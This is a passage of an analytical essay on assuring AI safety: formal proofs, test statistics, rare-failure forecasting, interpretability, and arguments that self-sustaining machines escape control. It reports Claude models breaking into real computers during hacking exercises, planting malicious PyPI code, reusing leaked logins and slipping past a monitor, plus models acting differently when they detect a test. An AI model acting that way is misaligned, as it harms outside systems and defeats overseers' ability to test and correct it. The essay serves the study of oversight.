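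Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general argument against the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably. They reason that if the world is predictable enough for that, an accurate enough world model must be possible. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about capable agents supports part of this argument. But a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome, and may need a much better model for that than an attacker needs to find one plan that works. The AI might also have a model that people cannot extract or understand.

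### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, is working on a version that doesn't require anyone to define harm in formal logic. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the system, which they and Bengio are developing at the research organisation LawZero. Its central part is an estimator that gives the probability of any event it is asked about. An operator could ask it how likely an agent's next action is to harm people, and block the action if the probability was too high.

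A second part, the generator, proposes hypotheses and explanations. It can be misleading without doing much damage, because the estimator judges what it produces.

The estimator is supposed to have no goals. Its training never rewards or penalises it for what its predictions cause. Its training data also attribute each claim to a source, so it would learn that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, rather than learning this as a fact. It might still have an incentive to influence events, like the oracle whose forecasts affect an election. To avoid this, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it what would happen if it gave various answers, but they say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

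Dalrymple and colleagues explain that the system uses many hypotheses rather than a single world model. It weights each hypothesis by how well it fits the data, and estimates harm as the weighted average of their predictions.

This average can limit the real risk. If the true hypothesis has a weight of at least q, the average must be at least q times the true probability of harm. It follows that

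true probability of harm ≤ estimated probability / q

The bound assumes that the system considers the true hypothesis, or one that makes the same prediction about harm. If it considers neither, q is zero and there is no bound. The system must also calculate the weights correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that an exact calculation is typically infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate it.

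Even when the true hypothesis is included, the bound is weak if that hypothesis has a small weight. Suppose that a hypothesis with a weight of 99 per cent gives an action a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, and one with a weight of 1 per cent gives it a 90 per cent chance. The weighted average is about 1 per cent, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 2 per cent would allow the action, even though it will probably cause harm if the second hypothesis is true. To keep the real chance of harm below one in a thousand whenever the true hypothesis has a weight of at least 1 per cent, the guardrail would have to block every action with an average above one in 100,000, which would also stop many harmless actions.

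Both this bound and the reactor's proof hold only if reality falls within an assumed set of possibilities. For the reactor, an engineer chose that set and can defend it. The Scientist AI would learn its hypotheses from data, so it could assess a new molecule or a misleading article, but nobody could be sure which dangers its hypotheses left out.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed and first led. The original plan, from early 2024, had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, a specialised AI to use them, and applications. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. In April 2025,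 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reported that nine teams would work on the applications.

ARIA cancelled the specialised AI in late 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

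Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (2026), adds that an early international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with more secure software and hardware.

ARIA's change of direction moves money towards software, which needs the simplest world models, so the programme will do less to test Dickson's objections. ARIA does not say that it made the change because proofs about the physical world had failed, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

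According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page as of early December 2026, the agency is giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can write security proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Another team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with companies to test applications.

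The programme has also funded theoretical research. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers among its grant holders. In April 2026 they published work on combining Lyapunov functions, which are mathematical certificates that a system is stable. Engineers will need such methods to prove a large plant safe by checking its parts.

ARIA's page does not mention any AI that already runs a plant, power grid or vehicle under a certificate like the reactor's. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

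## Failure rates too low to establish by testing

Where nobody can write a proof like the reactor's, developers have to judge a system by testing it. Testing works well for frequent failures, but it cannot easily show that a failure is extremely rare. Aviation engineers encountered this limit when airliners came to depend on software.

US regulators ask that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this target would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many systems that could cause one.

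Software does not wear out. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and does harm only when a particular combination of inputs arrives. Engineers also cannot add a safety margin in the usual way. A bridge that holds twice its expected load will hold lighter loads too, but a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

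(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The chance of a clean record falls to 5 per cent when pn = ln 20, or about 3, so it would be below 5 per cent if p were above 3/n. After a clean record, statisticians therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 3/n, and call this the rule of three.

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that a system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing.

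The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a company tests a model a million times and never sees a certain kind of failure. The true rate may be zero, but it could be three in a million. At a billion uses a day, that would mean 3,000 failures a day. The company would need 3 billion tests without a failure to show with the same confidence that there will be fewer than one a day.

Software tests cost much less than flight hours, so 3 billion of them may be affordable. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence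 available about it.

The 1993 article also shows how little a clean record proves. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only a one in eleven chance of running for another 10,000. An observer who starts with a strong opinion can finish with a strong one, but the test contributes little to it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to believe in a million hours of safe running but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

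### Removing bugs and comparing programs

Testers normally fix the faults they find, so a program should improve as testing goes on, and statisticians have models that project this improvement. But common faults show up first, and each later fault takes longer to find and improves the program less when removed. In data from one military control system, increasing testing nearly twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

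Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six experimental programs until it reached the aviation target. Finding the last necessary bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run.

Separate teams could also write three versions of a program, and the system could use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. That would meet the target, and testers could confirm each version's failure rate in a reasonable time.

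But people make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that using separate versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

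A modest dependence between versions is enough to make the calculation badly wrong, and a long test may not reveal it. Butler and Finelli consider a case in which versions like these fail together once in 10 million hours. The system is then about 300 times less reliable than calculated, yet a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure. A company that uses one AI model to check another faces the same problem, because testing each model separately does not show how often both will miss the same thing.

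### What aviation does instead

Regulators have mostly stopped asking for software failure rates. DO-178B, the industry's standard for airborne software, set no failure rate for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy results. Its successor takes the same position in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standards instead specify how teams should write, review and test their programs, with stricter rules where a failure would be more serious.

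Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice makes failures less likely without showing how unlikely they are. Nearly twenty years later, they complained that nobody had collected the evidence needed to settle this, such as how often a proved property turns out to be false.

Engineers also make a system easier to judge by changing a trusted design in small steps, keeping it simple, and separating the functions that matter for safety from the rest. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue for designs that need only simple reliability models with few interacting parts. Under their guidelines in the early 1990s, British nuclear regulators never credited safety-critical software with a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands, however good it was. If a plant needed a lower rate, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism.

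Finally, aircraft build up a service record, but even a perfect record could not show that they meet the target. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years. By the rule of three, a record with no catastrophic failures in that time would show only that the rate is below 3 in 100 million hours, and that bound is 30 times the target. A good record can also end suddenly. The Bell telephone network's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

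Making small changes to a trusted design works poorly for AI models. Companies replace a model within months, and training can change all of its parameters at once, so a new model is not a minor revision of the old one. Service records do build up much faster than in aviation, since a model used a billion times a day gets 3 billion trials in three days. But those trials come after release, when failures do real harm, and many failures, such as misleading answers, go unnoticed.

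The nuclear approach carries over best, because nobody has to understand the software. An operator can assume that a model will sometimes fail and put a simple independent limit, like the reactor's verifier, between the model and anything dangerous. The rule of three then applies to the limit and the model together, and engineers may be able to establish the limit's reliability in other ways. The approach works only for harms that a simple mechanism can detect.

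In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested a different way of stating confidence that suits long-lived systems. If the evidence makes an engineer 99 per cent sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, the chance that such a fault ever causes a failure is at most 1 per cent, however long the program runs. With a small failure rate, by contrast, the chance of at least one failure grows the longer the program runs. Testing alone cannot establish this confidence that a program has no dangerous fault, but a formal proof might, if its assumptions are secure.

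### Forecasting failures that tests never show

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or fail. A language model provides more information, because it assigns a probability to every word it might produce next. A tester can multiply the probabilities of the successive words in a particular dangerous sentence to find how likely the model is to produce it, even if it would do so only once in a billion attempts.

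*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, uses this kind of information to predict failures across far more queries than anyone has tested. For each test query, they estimate the "elicitation probability", the chance that it will make the model behave in the unwanted way. They then extrapolate from only the highest values, using the statistics of extreme events, much as engineers estimate the worst flood in 1,000 years from a century of records.

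Suppose a tester has 1,000 queries. A hundred of them have an elicitation probability above one in a billion, ten are above one in 10 million, and one is above one in 100,000. Asking each query once would almost certainly reveal no failures. But each time the threshold rises by a factor of 100, the number of queries above it falls by a factor of ten. If that pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about one in 1,000, and the worst of 100,000 will have about one in ten. Jones and colleagues use a transformed scale because this pattern would soon give probabilities above 1.

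They found that the method could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry over up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. Earlier work by Wu and Hilton (2024) had covered only the chance that a model would produce one particular word or word fragment in response to artificial prompts. The new method improves on the rule of three. If it extended the results of a million tests a thousandfold, it would cover a billion uses, or one day's use in the example above.

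A forecast this far ahead is sensitive to small errors in the pattern. If the probability in the example rose by a factor of 50 at each step instead of 100, the worst of 100,000 queries would have a probability of one in 40. Each further step would double the ratio between the two forecasts.

The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers search for queries that produce bad behaviour, or when people use the model in new ways. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and according to other work that Jones and colleagues cite, the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds grows predictably with the number of attempts. Testers also have to specify a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method gives no warning of failures that nobody has thought of.

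### The same record with different causes

Even unlimited observations can leave the most important question unanswered. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, distinguishes between observing what happens, changing something to see the effect, and working out what would have happened if things had been different.

Suppose a company's records show that an AI agent follows its rules whenever a monitor is running and breaks them whenever the monitor is off. Staff run the monitor in half of all sessions. The agent may follow the rules because it detects the monitor. Or staff may run the monitor only on work for customers, and the agent may break rules only in internal experiments, whether or not the monitor is running. Both explanations fit the records. If the company starts running the monitor in every session, the agent will always follow the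 rules under the first explanation, but only half the time under the second.

The causal hierarchy theorem, by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, shows that for almost every system of causes, observations alone do not determine what an intervention would do, so this problem is typical. The theorem does not rule out learning the effect by experiment, or by combining observations with sound assumptions about causes. Here, the company could run an experiment by switching the monitor on and off at random.

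Testers can run experiments, which gives them an advantage over someone reading old records, but they often cannot make the situation real, which is the condition that matters most. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that two systems can match on every test and still differ in deployment. One model might refuse to help design a weapon because the weapon could do harm, while another refuses because it recognises the question as a test. No number of tests will distinguish the two if the second model can recognise every test.

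Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on texts describing how evaluations work refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that awareness of testing can make a model look safer than it is. Großmann also cites a proof by Agarwal (2026) that a finite set of observations cannot in general certify a system's behaviour when there is no limit on its inputs.

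These arguments assume that the model can detect a difference between tests and real use. If a test gives the model exactly the same inputs as real use, the model cannot behave differently. Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying real tasks, but an agent that works for hours in the outside world collects a lot of information that is hard to imitate. It is also sometimes possible to remove a danger without finding it. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of model, a user can neutralise a planted backdoor that no efficient test would detect.

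### Tests that reached the real world

In 2026 several test assumptions failed at once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model was supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it had access to the real internet.

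In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It tried to get a phone number and some cryptocurrency, eventually registered with a disposable email address, and published the code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

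Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported three of the cases. Anthropic largely accepted the models' explanation then, but withdrew that judgement in its September assessment. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised about 1 per cent of it as real during the incident.

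Anthropic then intervened, as the causal hierarchy requires, by restarting the model partway through the incident with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the situation was real made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but hardly changed what it did. Only a message stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the code by its original route. In another experiment, a reminder of the permitted targets stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. Researchers could not have found either effect from the incident record alone.

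Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted behaviour this severe. None of them had included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they would also have left out this situation.

Anthropic has since built a simulated version. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 150 runs could still have a failure rate of 2 per cent. The models took the harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake in some way, which was true in this test. The results therefore don't establish what the newer models would do in a real system.

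Searching for past failures was also difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some that it should have included, so it missed the fourth incident. A later search of 481 million transcripts, far more than in any test, found nothing else as serious, but it could have missed cases it was unable to recognise. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it was shown that reasoning and about half when it was not.

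The incidents do not show that controlling such models is impossible. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. In Mythos 5's final training, the company had also left out some exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible. It now considers this a mistake and a likely contributing cause of the incidents.

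Isolation would not prevent every such case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Mythos 5 had deliberately been given internet access for the institute's test, and it again took unauthorised actions.

### Looking inside the model

If two models can behave identically in tests for different reasons, an engineer might be able to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. Littlewood and Strigini said a short test needs a good reason to expect success before it begins, and this examination could also supply that reason. An engineer who understood why a model refuses dangerous requests would need fewer trials to trust it.

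Nobody has that understanding yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers long aimed to break neural networks into parts and fully explain how the parts work together. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

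Partial tools are already in use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in ordinary words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, which counting passes and failures could not have revealed.

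But the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, and some of the tool's descriptions are false. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support some of Anthropic's monitors but are not reliable enough to be the main defence. For Mythos 5, they gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

They may soon matter more. Lindsey's team is concerned that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make their written reasoning less useful to overseers. In the September investigation, Anthropic's researchers still trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than any other evidence they had.

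## The argument that self-sustaining machines must escape control

After the hacking incidents of 2026, Anthropic could still cut its exercises off from the internet and train later models differently. People keep this power partly because AI depends on them for chips, electricity and repairs. Proponents of the substrate-needs convergence argument conclude that machines that no longer depended on people would slowly change the Earth to suit their hardware until people could not live on it, whatever goals the machines' designers had given them.

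Forrest Landry devised the argument, and Remmelt Ellen has written many of the essays that present it. Will Petillo has written a more accessible series. Its introduction, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, sets out the theory that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with biological life, even in principle, and that the only way to be safe from AGI is therefore not to build it.

### Which machines, and how safe

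Ellen first called these machines "self-sufficient learning machinery" and later "fully autonomous AI". Both terms cover any collection of artificial parts that keeps learning from its surroundings and can run, repair and replace itself without people. Such a collection would have to include mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations as well as computers. A fully automated economy would qualify even if no single program ran it.

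No such machines exist. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), Ellen does not expect them within the next few years. She also mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never build them, because the supply chains would cost too much and human workers adapt to surprises in ways that machines do not.

Remmelt Ellen's standard of safety is low. Ellen defines AI as safe if the conditions it causes stay within the range that people need to survive, so a world where people were poor and powerless would count as safe. Ellen also doesn't require certainty, only a sound guarantee that the chance of human extinction is acceptably low over a long period, and suggests 500 years. This standard is much weaker than Yampolskiy's, which requires complete safety.

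Many arguments about AI risk concern an AI's plans. In what researchers call instrumental convergence, an AI with almost any goal might seek resources because they would help it reach that goal. Substrate-needs convergence requires no plan. Chip makers use temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person, and finished chips work in air that nobody could breathe. Suppose some parts of the machinery happen to make their surroundings hotter or more toxic in a way that leads to more of those parts being made. Those parts will become more common, even if no program in the system aims at this.

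### No bound on harm, or certain harm

Ellen draws two conclusions that need different evidence. The first is that nobody can put a sound upper limit on the chance that such machinery kills everyone. The second is that this chance approaches 100 per cent over time.

Someone who finds a sealed crate they cannot open may be unable to put any limit on the chance that it contains a bomb. That is a good reason to leave the crate alone, but it isn't evidence that the crate will explode. Ellen likewise considers the lack of a limit reason enough never to build the machinery. A reader can agree and still doubt that extinction would be certain.

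### Nine steps

Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, lays out the argument for eventual certainty in nine steps. In shortened form they are:

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even it cannot foresee.
3. Some of these effects lead some of its parts to pursue growth more than it intended.
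4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals from selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Silicon machines and biological life have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
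9. The machinery therefore destroys all biological life in the end, as a side effect.

Petillo argues that this is plausible, without saying whether it is true. The first two steps are hard to dispute. The seventh requires machinery to impose its conditions on the whole planet, and it needs more support than Petillo gives it. He points to the deadly conditions in which factories produce silicon wafers, but those conditions exist inside sealed equipment, and people live near chip factories.

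Petillo, Ellen and several readers agree that the dispute turns mainly on the fifth step. Petillo says that the control needed differs in kind from the control possible, so extra intelligence or resources could not close the gap, but adds that a proof is beyond the scope of the essay. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not give one. Ellen asked whether the reader would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar formal language, and wanted people to spend at least a fifth as much time understanding the argument as Ellen spends explaining it to them. Nobody can check a proof without seeing it, even if unfamiliar arguments take time to understand, and members of the group have granted that nobody has written a formal proof.

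### The control loop and its limits

Ellen's evidence for the fifth step begins with much the same five operations that Landry listed, arranged as a loop that any controller has to keep repeating. Ellen alleges a limit at each:

| Operation | Alleged limit |
|---|---|
| Sense the surroundings | Sensors miss most events, and differences too small to measure can grow |
| Model them | A finite memory cannot hold a full description of a larger world, or of code that the machinery has yet to learn |
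| Simulate what will happen | For some processes, no calculation is faster than waiting for the result |
| Compare the result with a standard | Whether an effect is an error depends on its context |
| Correct the difference | Corrections arrive late and reach only some places |

Ellen also cites the good regulator theorem as a limit on modelling, but the theorem is too weak to establish one. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* illustrates the limit on comparison with a filter that could block the word "kill", though the word might refer to a film, to stopping a law or to murder. Deciding which effects are errors is even harder at the scale of a whole economy.

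Ellen adds that the gaps in each operation compound. If each operation deals correctly with 99 per cent of the relevant effects, all five together deal with 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, and 5 per cent escape. However, the loop repeats, so if an effect persists and each pass has an independent 95 per cent chance of dealing with it, only about one such effect in 8,000 survives three passes. The chances are not independent for an effect that the sensors cannot detect at all, which survives every pass.

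These limits are real, but they show only that control is incomplete, like a thermostat's control of temperature. Chin and colleagues accept that no system can counter every variation in its environment. They infer that everyone loses control to some extent, and that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component all the time.

Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete, and says the question is whether the control possible exceeds the control necessary. The limits in the table bear on how much control is possible, but are little help in working out how much is necessary. Similarly, no bridge can carry an unlimited load, but to show that a bridge will collapse, an engineer must also calculate the load it will have to carry.

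### Why selection might win

Ellen starts by arguing that a controller can respond only to what it measures and computes, while selection responds to everything about a part that affects whether it lasts or gets copied, including effects that nobody has measured.

Corrections can even make the problem worse. If a controller removes every harmful variant it can detect, only those it cannot detect remain, just as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Ellen therefore expects selection to favour the lethal effects that nobody can correct. Ellen thinks a second controller would not help, because it would have to keep learning and maintaining itself to keep up, and so would be another fully autonomous AI in need of control.

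Petillo compares the escaping variants to cancer. The immune system destroys most cancerous cells, but some resist it and kill the body. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligence would do better or worse than an immune system. Size alone does not determine the answer, since elephants have dozens of times as many cells as people but die of cancer less often.

But elephants that resisted cancer left more offspring, so selection improved their defences. Machinery that harmed only people would gain nothing by protecting them. Ellen points out that a variant which harms people may help the rest of the machinery to spread, so selection may remove the safeguard as a burden. This is the strongest part of the case. People have a lasting reason to preserve the biosphere because they depend on it, but self-sustaining machines would have no such reason.

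Critics have replied that evolution is too crude and slow to overcome an intelligent designer. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen grants that a computer could run a better search algorithm, and that natural selection took about four billion years to produce a species able to destroy itself. But Ellen answers that evolution is a physical process that isn't confined to the code a machine computes, and that it doesn't have to wait for random mutations. Machines can copy working code from one another in milliseconds and replace hardware within weeks, so selection would have useful, tested variants to work on.

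Ellen concludes that extinction would take at most a few hundred years. In one supporting calculation, energy use keeps growing as it has in the past, and waste heat makes the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. This shows that the growth must stop at some point, whoever runs the economy, but not that nobody could stop it sooner. Ellen says that proper calculations of the rate are "above my paygrade", and that Landry and Sandberg planned to work through some of the reasoning at a workshop but got distracted by other discussions.

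### What selection needs

Selection acts on an unnoticed effect only if the machinery's parts differ from one another, they pass those differences on to later parts, and the differences affect which parts last or get copied. If a fan vibrates because its bearings are worn, and a factory builds a replacement fan from the original design, the new fan does not inherit the vibration.

An engineer can therefore concentrate on copying, without tracking everything each part does. The factory could build only from a locked set of designs and compare each copy with the original. This would stop most accidental changes from spreading, but not deliberate ones, because learning is useful only if the machinery keeps what it has learned. Ellen defines fully autonomous AI as AI that never stops learning, so the argument does not cover machinery that repairs itself from fixed designs. Such machinery might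 be safer, but it would adapt less well to new conditions.

A simple model shows how much control learned changes would require. Suppose that an unwanted variant multiplies by 1 + s, relative to the rest of the machinery, in each round of copying. Inspectors then remove a share c of its copies. The variant dies out if

(1 + s)(1 − c) < 1

which means that c must be greater than s/(1 + s). A variant with a 10 per cent advantage dies out if inspectors remove more than about 9 per cent of its copies in each round. One that doubles every round dies out if they remove more than half. However large the advantage, the necessary share is below 100 per cent, so imperfect inspection can be enough.

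Inspection can also fail badly. If inspectors remove only 5 per cent of the copies of a variant with a 10 per cent advantage, the variant still grows by 4.5 per cent a round. Starting at one part in a billion, it would equal the rest of the machinery after about 470 rounds. If inspectors cannot recognise a variant, c is zero, and any advantage is enough for it to spread.

The fifth step then becomes the more definite claim that, however people design the machinery, some variant will sooner or later spread faster than inspectors can remove it, and that the variants that do so will harm people. Ellen gives reasons to worry about this, because variants that are hard to recognise have an advantage. But a change that makes the planet uninhabitable must alter something people need, such as air, water, food or temperature. Inspectors could monitor these directly, though they would have to notice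 the change in time and still be able to act.

Ellen argues that as machinery grows, it can control a smaller share of its own effects, because the possible interactions multiply faster than the parts. A thousand parts form 499,500 pairs, and 2,000 parts form about four times as many. Engineers usually deal with this by restricting which parts can affect each other. If the thousand parts work in 100 groups of ten, and each group interacts with the others only through a single channel, the number of pairs to check falls to 9,450. Parts may still affect each other in unintended ways, however, as the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws showed.

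### Objections and answers

Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen at length online, found the ecological perspective valuable but thought that the claim of logical impossibility weakened it. Porter wrote that the argument shows, at best, that the problem is unsolvable in practice. It is easy to imagine simple worlds in which an intelligent system controls its own evolution, so Porter asked what makes such control impossible in the real world for every possible mind.

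Ellen answered that evolution works across a much larger range of effects than any controller can, and that anyone who disagrees must show selection is simple enough for the machinery to model. Ellen also reported that another reader of the exchange found the claim that evolution would overwhelm control "more asserted than proven".

Porter is right about the logic, because a claim about "any system of any type" must hold even in the simple worlds Porter had in mind, and the model above, with enough inspection, is one of them. A larger range of effects does not prove the claim, since most of those effects may be harmless or may never pass to later parts. But Ellen also replied, fairly, that if the problem is unsolvable in practice, that would justify restricting AI development.

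Porter's best-known counterexample was the sacred cow. Hindus in India could have raised cattle mainly for meat, but most have refused to eat them for thousands of years. A civilisation of machines might have a similarly lasting custom of leaving the Earth alone. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution, and that people and cows need much the same surroundings. Some Indians do slaughter or export cattle, and Ellen argued that machines would need virtually 100 per cent restraint to avoid killing everyone.

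The point about age is weak because 4,000 years is eight times the period at issue, though machines might go through many more generations in that time. The difference in physical needs matters more. Restraint must be nearly complete only if a few offenders can do irreversible harm before the others stop them. India still has cattle although some people kill them, but a few machines that released a lethal gas might leave no time for enforcement.

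Porter had also suggested that the machines could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to leave for another island. Some machines might go, but others would do better by staying.

Another commenter argued that an AI that was intelligent enough and cared about people would notice the danger. Before acting on the world, it could design a successor with so much error correction that its goals would effectively never change. If that were impossible, it could shut down itself and every other AI. Ellen replied that this argument assumes the ability in dispute and overstates what error correction can do. Correcting stored data is easy if a reliable copy exists, but there is no such copy of the right way to act in a new situation.

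Both have a point. The commenter did not show that a design of this kind exists, and an AI that reasons by proof also has difficulty trusting its successor. But Ellen did not show that the design is impossible, and the commenter's last option, shutting down, does not require controlling evolution for centuries. A well-meaning AI could also keep itself dependent on people by refusing to automate the last few jobs on which its survival depended. Petillo replied that someone else might then build an AI without this restriction. That is a serious worry, but it concerns what people would choose to build and does not show that every possible design must fail.

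Petillo acknowledged the central difficulty in the same discussion. The claim that an AI's complexity must outgrow its capacity for control depends, Petillo wrote, on complicated mathematics from control theory that Petillo did not understand well enough to present.

### Failure over many revisions

In 2006 Yudkowsky described what an impossibility proof would have to show, in a passage that Ellen quotes. One version is that an AI cannot copy or modify itself many times while keeping the cumulative chance of failure both low and bounded. Everything depends on how the chance of failure changes from one revision to the next. Suppose that it is 1 in 10,000 at the first revision:

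| Chance of failure at later revisions | Total after 10,000 revisions | Total if revisions never end |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first value | 0.1% | 100% |
| Halves each time | Just under 0.02% | 0.02% |

The top row is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000. In the bottom row, the chances add up to at most 2 in 10,000, however long the process runs. In general, if each chance is below 100 per cent and applies to a system that has not failed so far, eventual failure is certain exactly when the chances add up to infinity.

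The middle row shows that Ellen's two conclusions are separate. Failure is certain in the end, but its cumulative probability would take more than 10^4,000 revisions to reach 63 per cent. A proof that harm is eventually certain therefore need not show any appreciable risk within 500 years. When a reader suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, Petillo denied it but gave no failure rate.

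The top row should still worry engineers. Machinery that revised itself once a week would go through about 26,000 revisions in 500 years. If every revision were equally likely to fail, keeping the total chance of failure below 1 per cent would require a chance of less than 1 in 2.6 million per revision. By the rule of three, showing this by testing would take nearly 8 million trial revisions without a failure.

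Nobody knows which row would apply. The chance of failure might fall if each revision made the machinery better at checking the next one, or rise if each made the machinery more complicated.

### Copies that vote

The machinery could also use majority voting, like a system that runs three versions of a program. If each of three computers fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the majority fails with probability

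3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this is about 3 in a million. Five computers would reduce it to about 1 in 100 million. Random bit flips come close to this ideal case, so machinery could preserve a fixed text, including a statement of its goals, for a very long time.

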